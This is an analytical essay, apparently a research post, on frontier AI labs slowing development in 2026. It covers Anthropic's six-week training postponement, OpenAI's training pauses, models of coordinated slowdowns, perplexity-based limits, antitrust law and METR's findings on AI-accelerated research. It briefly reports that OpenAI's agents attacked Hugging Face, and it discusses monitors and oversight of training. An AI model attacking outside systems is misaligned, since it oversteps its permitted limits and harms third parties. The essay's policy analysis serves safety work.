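On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed training its next model. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's earlier training pauses had followed accidents, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Astra were held back only after their training was finished.

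He said Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others will follow, including some who lead the work on making models more capable. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters of chips, has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is replacing outside software components with its own.

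Smaller research projects continued. Amodei acknowledged in a note that they would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Separately, it is holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

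The announced dates are imprecise. With New Year's Day as the earliest start, a run planned for 20 November would be at least six weeks late, and one planned for 1 November would be at least almost nine weeks late. The estimates below use six weeks.

In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on October 26, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month. It said it did so to prevent theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This is presumably the delay that Amodei announced in November, when he added alignment as a purpose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

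### Four months for Mythos

Earlier in the year Anthropic had held back a model for much longer. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary on his essay, *Same Song, New Ticker*, quotes the post.

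The Mythos hold lasted four months, almost three times as long as the six-week delay, but it postponed only a release, so it probably did less to postpone transformative AI. A company can still use a withheld model to speed up its own AI development. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI.

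So Anthropic gave up part of its commercial lead without slowing its own research. The hold protected the public from misuse, and it may have slowed some followers, who could not train on the outputs of a model they could not reach. (Its protection was imperfect even then, since an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.)

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's delays began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The company immediately stopped research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to new, more secure systems first, and many runs involving its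 next model, Astra, were still waiting in mid-August.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while OpenAI trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Pretraining needs neither tools nor internet access, so it could have continued throughout.

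The September pause also covered testing the most capable models and letting them use tools. It lasted 11 days, until early October. With the two weeks in the summer, the pauses total 25 days, not counting the extra wait for the largest run. The cause is clearer than in Anthropic's case because specific incidents and a specific capability threshold came first.

OpenAI's new monitoring might slow it for longer than either pause. Automated monitors now check all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computation as the work they check. If all its work needed this much monitoring, the same chips would do a sixth less useful work, a loss that would take about 25 days to make up with effective compute growing 15x a year. The actual delay is shorter because most pretraining isn't monitored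 this way, and more efficient monitors may reduce it further. However, the monitoring continues to use computation after training resumes.

### From six weeks to a few days

Anthropic's postponement can delay the frontier only if Anthropic is in the lead, and that was unclear in November. The company had released Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful model so far, on the 9th. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed on the 17th. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and it says the last, released on the 18th, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had published Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 4th, and it scored 0.6 points behind the original GPT-6 Astra on one index. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan attack on Amodei's essay, uses the Google and Moonshot releases to argue that rivals aren't slowing down.

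The companies had trained these models before Anthropic's run was due to start, so the releases don't show that anyone sped up because Anthropic waited. They do suggest that its lead, if it had one, was short. Amodei himself wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". That is closer to an upper limit on *L*, the distance to the next developer, than to an estimate of it. Here is what the earlier rule gives for a six-week postponement:

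| Anthropic's lead | Share of the delay recovered | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | None | 42 days |
| Three months | Half | 21 days |
| Two weeks | Half | 7 days |
| No lead | Any | None |

Anthropic could plausibly recover half of the six-week delay. If its effective compute keeps growing at 15x a year, it will be about 37% higher after six weeks. A run that would have taken three months could then take about 66 days and finish 18 days late, provided that Anthropic can use the new chips and methods for it immediately. During the postponement, it can also use the chips reserved for the run to do experiments or more reinforcement learning on existing models.

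The AI Futures Project's model gives a much lower estimate, with the postponement delaying dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If Anthropic's lead was at least six weeks, the estimate implies that 93 to 95% of the delay disappears, presumably because research and development continue while the large run waits. Kwa's criticism showed that the model is sensitive to its assumptions, but even an estimate five times as high would be only about two weeks.

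As calculated earlier, a six-week delay would reduce a ten-hour time horizon by about two hours. A delay of two and a half days would reduce it by less than ten minutes. Anthropic's next model may therefore reach customers six weeks later with almost no delay to transformative AI.

There were about 600 alignment researchers in 2025, and two and a half extra days for each of them add up to around four years of one person's work. The 100 or more employees whom Anthropic is moving would do that much work in about two weeks, although many of them will work on security and monitoring, not alignment research. Roger Dearnaley thought people should judge the delay together with the company's other costly steps, including the transfers, in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post about the announcement. The transfers buy time only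 to the extent that losing those people slows Anthropic's capabilities work. That effect may be small, since computing power seems to limit progress more than staff do.

### Burning a lead or dropping out

Carlsmith distinguishes burning a lead, where a company slows down but speeds up again before the next developer passes it, from dropping out of the race, where it stops competing at the frontier. Even a permanent exit can't directly delay the frontier by more than *L*.

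Dropping out could also lengthen the delay by removing one source of competition and new methods, and a famous company's exit might frighten governments into acting. But the company's engineers and chips would probably go to the companies that remained, which could shorten the delay. Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If its rivals took over even part of that, they might move faster than before.

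The main objection to stopping alone is that a less careful developer may build the dangerous systems first. In Dearnaley's invented example, AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Anthropic dropping out would lower the chance by 20 percentage points, unless its exit made the others safer. He concludes that a company can rationally ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone.

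The same numbers give a less discouraging result for a short delay. Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if the careful company stays ahead and *b* the chance if a rival takes over. Suppose that the delay raises *a* by *g*, but with probability *q* it costs the company its lead. The delay is worthwhile if

*(1 − q)(a + g) + qb > a*, or *g > q(a − b) / (1 − q)*.

With *a* at 80%, *b* at 60% and a one-in-ten chance of losing the lead, the delay has to improve the company's own chances by only 2.2 percentage points. The claim that six weeks of work on security and alignment can do that is debatable but not absurd. The calculation leaves out any benefit the rival gets from the extra time, and including it would make the delay look better.

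How much a delay must gain depends on *a − b*, and people who disagree about Anthropic disagree about the size of that difference. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe laboratory. Someone who agrees might put *b* at 75%, and then a gain of about half a point is enough. Another commenter, Afterimage, guesses that Amodei believes the risk would be very low, possibly under 1%, if his own company reached superintelligence first. With *a* at 99% and *b* at 60%, the delay would have to raise *a* by more than four points, but *a* can rise by only one. A chief executive with that much confidence in his own company would refuse any delay with more than about a 2.5% chance of losing the lead. Anthropic did wait, which is mild evidence that Amodei is less confident than that, or that he thought Anthropic would not lose the lead in six weeks.

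Amodei also argues for staying near the front because a company there can lead the industry toward safer practices by example, as job candidates and customers then ask its competitors for the same things. He says this works best for the leader, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If rivals copied the postponement, the delay to the frontier could exceed anything in the table above. OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on superintelligence on the same day, but the proposal had no timeline or threshold, and OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay.

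He also rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay that Anthropic did not recover would use up an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. Lifland, by contrast, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead, and that the United States should therefore pause research now to show China it is serious about negotiating an international slowdown.

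The security work may matter more than the waiting. Someone who steals a model's weights catches up with that model at once. If better security lowers the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and a theft would eliminate a nine-month lead, the work preserves 27 days of lead on average. Those days delay AI development only if Anthropic or the government later decides to use them that way.

Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would discover this in time and then act on it. Anthropic also has incentives to continue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. He also concluded that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic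 would not slow down unless the industry did. The six-week postponement is a short exception to that.

### Nobody outside saw the calendar

It is hard for anyone outside Anthropic to confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original November date and that none will see the day pretraining starts. On LessWrong, a commenter called Archimedes suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and might now be using its chips for their later training, as it would have done anyway. Freedom Bunker quotes an X user who accused the company of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as moral restraint.

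The prospectus is the best evidence that the postponement was sincere. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also filed it before November, so it probably didn't invent the safety explanation after missing the date. But it could have foreseen in October that its chips or data would be late. Another LessWrong reader, Jacob Young, expected that an employee would expose a fake pause, but an employee might struggle to tell a sincere postponement from an ordinary change of plan. The evaluators working inside Anthropic could tell more easily if the company showed them the training schedule from before the decision, the reasons recorded at the time and how it used the chips in the meantime. METR's visit shows the limits of such access, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

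Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to start training, so it could call the work finished in January because rivals have released something better. Amodei writes that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants Congress to let the government block the training of models that pose an unacceptable risk, and he proposes a legally required waiting period before a new model helps build the next. Until such a law exists, Anthropic could make its delay easier to judge by publishing the tests that the new security has to pass before training starts, so that outsiders would know if it went ahead without passing them.

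The suspicion of a publicity motive rests mostly on timing. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest share offering on record. The essay appeared eleven days later, and the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful of the delay, notes that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the essay. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 arriving ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models ten days before the share offering. Penn answered this sort of complaint by saying that Anthropic had "called for pacing, not pausing".

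Anthropic could have wanted good publicity and still have delayed the training run. In October it listed the delay among the risks to its business, which was unlikely to bring good publicity. It also had a commercial motive, because a company that plans to spend heavily on a new model wants to stop thieves from copying it. That motive makes the postponement more believable, but it also means that campaigners for a slowdown can't claim all the credit. A further delay in January would be better evidence that Anthropic will wait for the sake of safety, especially if a rival had clearly moved ahead by then.

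## Agreements between rival companies to slow together

A company that waits alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. If rival companies agree to wait together, they can delay it until the first developer outside their agreement catches up, but each could gain by cheating while the others wait.

Carlsmith thinks people overstate this worry. His example has two countries racing to build superintelligence, but it also applies to two companies. The chance of human extinction is 50% if a company builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each company prefers a future that it shapes to one that its rival shapes, and ranks a future in which neither rushed between the two.

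To find the best choices, give extinction a value of 0 and the company's own future a value of 1. Suppose the rival's future is worth 0.5 and the shared one 0.75, and that each side is equally likely to win a race. The company's prospects are then:

| | Rival rushes | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Company rushes | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Company waits | 0.20 | 0.675 |

The company does best by making the same choice as its rival. If the rival waits, rushing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which outweighs what the company would gain by winning. It is stable for both to rush or for both to wait, since neither side would want to change its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each leave to catch a hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Grace's model is also a stag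 hunt when the chance of catastrophe is between 45 and 90%.

More generally, let *b* be the risk if one company rushes alone, *s* the risk if nobody does, and *m* the value of the shared future. Waiting together is stable if

*m > (1 − b) / (1 − s)*.

With Carlsmith's numbers, *m* has to be above 0.56. A company that puts the risk at 10% if it rushes and 2% if nobody does would need *m* to be above 0.92. A company that denies the risk never has a reason to wait, and Carlsmith notes that it wouldn't want an agreement under which everybody slows down. Its rivals' best reply is then to race as well. Companies may find the condition easier to meet than countries do, because an engineer at Anthropic presumably fears a future shaped by OpenAI less than one shaped by a hostile government. But the model leaves out revenue, which a waiting company loses whether or not extinction occurs.

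With the values in the table, the company does better by waiting only if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to wait too. If it has five rivals and a single cheat is enough to restart the race, it must think each one is about 86% likely to keep its word. Carlsmith warns that pessimism about rivals can be self-fulfilling, since a company that expects its rivals to race will race too.

The prospects for an agreement are better if a second company racing adds to the danger. In this example, if two companies racing at once raised the risk of extinction above 73%, a company would do best to wait even if its rival raced.

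### The charter and the employees' statement

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and it has not announced that any rival has met both conditions, so the promise has not delayed any training.

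Keeping the promise could slow the leading company down or speed it up. If OpenAI stopped competing with a company just ahead of it, that company could wait until the third-placed developer caught up. But if OpenAI also handed over chips and engineers, the leader might finish sooner. The promise also fits poorly with OpenAI's more recent position that many companies should succeed, rather than one winning the race.

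In July 2026, employees of the leading companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that called on the American government to back an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). This was a more modest request than a slowdown. A copy of the list of signatories by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 entries on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement.

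The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development but disagreed about whether anyone should use them. A vice-president of AI research at Meta called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and thought it might never be necessary, but argued that nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. She wanted any system to rest on evidence instead of arbitrary thresholds. A signatory from OpenAI was unsure what form the tools should take. (Both comments come from a video summary, *Pacing the Frontier – why the labs suddenly want a brake pedal*.)

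The AI Futures Project takes "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a certain capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. IFP, a think tank in Washington, calls the term vague and proposes a conditional version, in which experts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed the threshold would then have an incentive to shift resources. The employees signed as individuals, so the statement did not oblige any company to delay training.

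### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for a slowdown, though not a halt to training. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment.

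Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). He now agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would delay only their release. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

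Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk-assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model design. METR can publicly object to a removal if it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

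Most of Anthropic's evaluators have less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture and in October was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

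The evaluators' announced powers let them inspect and publish, but not order Anthropic to postpone a training run. They could support an agreement by telling rivals whether Anthropic was keeping its word, and a yes or no might be enough. An evaluator could confirm that no run above an agreed size had started, and wouldn't have to reveal how many chips the company owned or what it planned to train. A large run should be hard to hide from someone with access to internal systems because it uses so many of the company's chips for so long. Small experiments that improve methods are much harder to track, and they could undo much of the delay.

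But this works only if several companies admit evaluators. If Anthropic alone does, OpenAI can find out whether Anthropic is waiting, while Anthropic still has to guess whether OpenAI is. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, complain that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

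The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September, could help rival companies slow together. According to Anthropic, it includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Altman has said that the companies also agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. The accord is the closest thing to an industry-wide agreement so far, but it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require any company to delay training. A company might also satisfy a pledge like this with a narrow review that gives its rivals no information about its training schedule.

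### A limit based on perplexity

To slow down together, companies need to agree on what they are limiting. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a measure called perplexity. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. To calculate its perplexity, researchers take a text that the model has not seen in training, note the probability *q* it gave to each token that actually came next, and average −ln *q* over the whole text. This average is the log-perplexity, and *e* raised to that power is the perplexity. For example, a model that gave a probability of 1/2 to every token that came next would have a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better predictions.

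OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexities on the company's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these are perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could discover many better pretraining methods in quick succession as early as 2027, and doubts that progress on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

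He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The condition for crossing it might be having a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training computation as the basis for a limit, which is that it would cover both inputs to pretraining, computation and methods. A cap on computation leaves developers free to improve their methods, which is why estimates of the delay from such a cap vary so much. Developers could also apply a perplexity limit before a large run begins, because they can forecast the run's score from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made a similar point in a personal capacity, calling perplexity directionally much better than computation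 alone.

But the measure doesn't capture gains from later training. As Pachocki acknowledges, learning to reason step by step makes a model far more capable without reducing its perplexity. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score despite being almost three years apart. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, it grows about 25-fold in that time. A developer that stopped at an agreed perplexity could therefore still use reinforcement learning to make its models much more capable.

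Companies' perplexity scores are also difficult to compare. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a text of 1,000 characters, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 250. A model that divides the text into 250 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1, while one that uses 200 longer tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.25, although both predict the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for this, but not for differences in training data. Rivals also can't run OpenAI's test, because they don't have its internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers the laboratories' scores not directly comparable.

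*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing models by perplexity can favour a confident model over a more accurate one. For example, suppose two models answer a series of questions that each have two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time, so its preferred answer is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.67. The second gives the right answer 99% on nine questions out of ten and 40% on the tenth. It is wrong on the tenth question, but its log-perplexity is 0.10, the better score. This is a smaller problem for Pachocki, because he wants a warning of new abilities rather than a test of accuracy. He also proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements.

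If companies did adopt a limit, the delay would depend on how long it took to meet the condition for crossing it. Suppose the condition is a new monitoring method, which is ready in September. If the leader reaches the limit in January and its rival in May, the leader waits eight months and the rival four, then both resume together. The agreement would delay the frontier by up to eight months, but it would also erase the leader's four-month lead. That gives a leader a reason to refuse the agreement, or to insist on a limit so distant that it hardly matters.

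None of this has happened yet. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, citing Reuters, reports that he also did not say who would verify compliance. Only OpenAI has clearly acted, by publishing its scores even though they help competitors see where it stands.

Eight days later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman turned the proposal into two principles. First, there should be limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They thought the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model. They also wrote that they would rather never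 build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and invited every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment.

Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. The statement contains no number, date or enforcer, so OpenAI can continue training without breaking it. Anthropic's postponement, announced the same day, did change a training schedule, but it did not depend on anyone else's promise.

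### The antitrust problem

American competition law makes an agreement risky even for companies that all want one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to develop stronger models more slowly could look like an agreement to limit output.

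An agreement between rivals to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their motive is good. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that it could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies would have to distinguish their agreement from this ban, perhaps by showing that they were restricting a dangerous activity and not protecting their profits.

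Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow down with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The research agreement is much easier to defend in court, but it wouldn't buy time. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects some protection, including judgement under the rule of reason, but an agreement to slow down would hardly qualify as joint research.

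Amodei suggests government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Holland & Knight discusses a new safe harbour, a law that would protect specified agreements from antitrust claims. A narrow one might cover agreed safety thresholds but not prices, customers or the sharing of business plans. An American waiver would not protect companies from antitrust law abroad. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that companies have nobody to ask for a comparable waiver in Europe.

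A federal law that set the limits would avoid most of these antitrust difficulties, since companies would be following the law rather than an agreement with each other. Companies can also slow down in parallel without agreeing to. This might be enough if they are in a stag hunt, where each has a reason to wait once it can see the others waiting. Independent evaluators could show each company that the others are waiting, although an evaluator who passed one company's plans to another might create a new antitrust problem.

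Antitrust law can't be the whole explanation for the lack of progress, because it doesn't stop OpenAI from setting its own perplexity limit and publishing it, along with the condition under which it would continue past it. A better explanation for OpenAI's reluctance is the fear that its rivals would pass the limit without it.

### What the biologists did

Scientists have voluntarily paused research before. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. Berg and his colleagues feared that such bacteria might escape and spread disease.

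Several of the scientists who called for the pause worked on recombinant DNA, so the request applied to their own work too. As far as is known, researchers in other laboratories complied. The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Scientists there replaced it with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous, and agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American work, required similar precautions from the researchers it paid.

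The biologists had planned the conference when they called for the pause, so everyone knew roughly when they would discuss ending it. The pause covered only certain experiments, so researchers could continue their other work. Nobody had yet built a large business on the technique. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976.

Competition soon made compliance harder. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to clone the gene for insulin, used a carrier for the DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. This broke rules that were less than a year old, even though the institutes could have withdrawn funding. AI companies have far more at stake because they would have to postpone their main product. A leading AI company might lose customers in seven months,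 whereas a biologist in 1974 mainly risked being beaten to a discovery.

An agreement between AI companies has two advantages over the biologists' agreement. It could cover most frontier training with only a handful of members, and a training run that occupies a data centre for months is easier to detect than an experiment in a test tube. The biologists had little to rely on except trust, but AI companies could use evaluators to check compliance.

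### How much time agreements have gained

By early December 2026, agreements between companies had not directly delayed any known training run. OpenAI had never had to act on its charter promise, and the White House accord concerns controls and evaluation. The other proposals had endorsements, but none had terms binding a company to delay training.

Public support from Altman and Musk in September may have had a small indirect effect by making it easier for Anthropic to postpone its run. In the AI Futures Project's model, that postponement causes a delay of two to three days. If their support accounted for half of that, which is a generous assumption, it would have gained about a day.

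A real agreement could buy much more time. If all the leading American developers stopped large training runs for six months, nobody outside the agreement would take the lead in that time, because Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average. If the companies later made up half the delay, the net delay would be three months.

An agreement among American companies alone would probably not achieve the one or two years of delay that Amodei hopes for. If the companies stopped, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months. Slowing down instead of stopping wouldn't lengthen the delay. If the American companies worked at half speed, Chinese developers would take 14 months to catch up, but the Americans would then be only seven months behind where they would otherwise have been. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers ran short of chips or of American models to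 copy. Otherwise, a delay of a year or more requires China's participation, so Amodei's second step depends on his third.

Even if campaigning for the six-month agreement had only a 5% chance of success, the expected delay would be about four and a half days, which is longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of the delay from the postponement that Anthropic actually made.

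## A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

When Anthropic postponed its next training run, it also committed to wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend that period.

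The rule targets recursive self-improvement. Companies already use each model to help build its successor, and if the successor is better at this work, the model after that arrives sooner. If the first cycle takes 120 days and each new model shortens the next cycle by a fifth, the first four cycles last 120, 96, 77 and 61 days, and the tenth lasts 16. Mathematically, infinitely many cycles fit into 600 days. A shortage of chips or ideas would end this at some point, but nobody knows when.

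Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei thinks AI cannot yet build its successor without human involvement, but may be able to soon. The time the rule gains today depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research.

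### Twice the pace of a year earlier

The best outside evidence comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Its researchers saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training computation, and held about 15 interviews with staff. thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

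METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. On these estimates, Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace, and would be improving them at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI therefore contributes 40% of today's progress, mostly by assisting researchers. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

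Anthropic estimated a somewhat smaller speed-up, of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 and later 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that a public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time.

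Other measures suggest a much larger effect, but they cover only part of the work:

- Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.
- Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, as Scientific American reports.
- On Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.
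- In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model put themselves at about 12 times their unaided productivity, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, and in May it had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026). The code figure may be more useful. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even if he is right, the company's progress would not double, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

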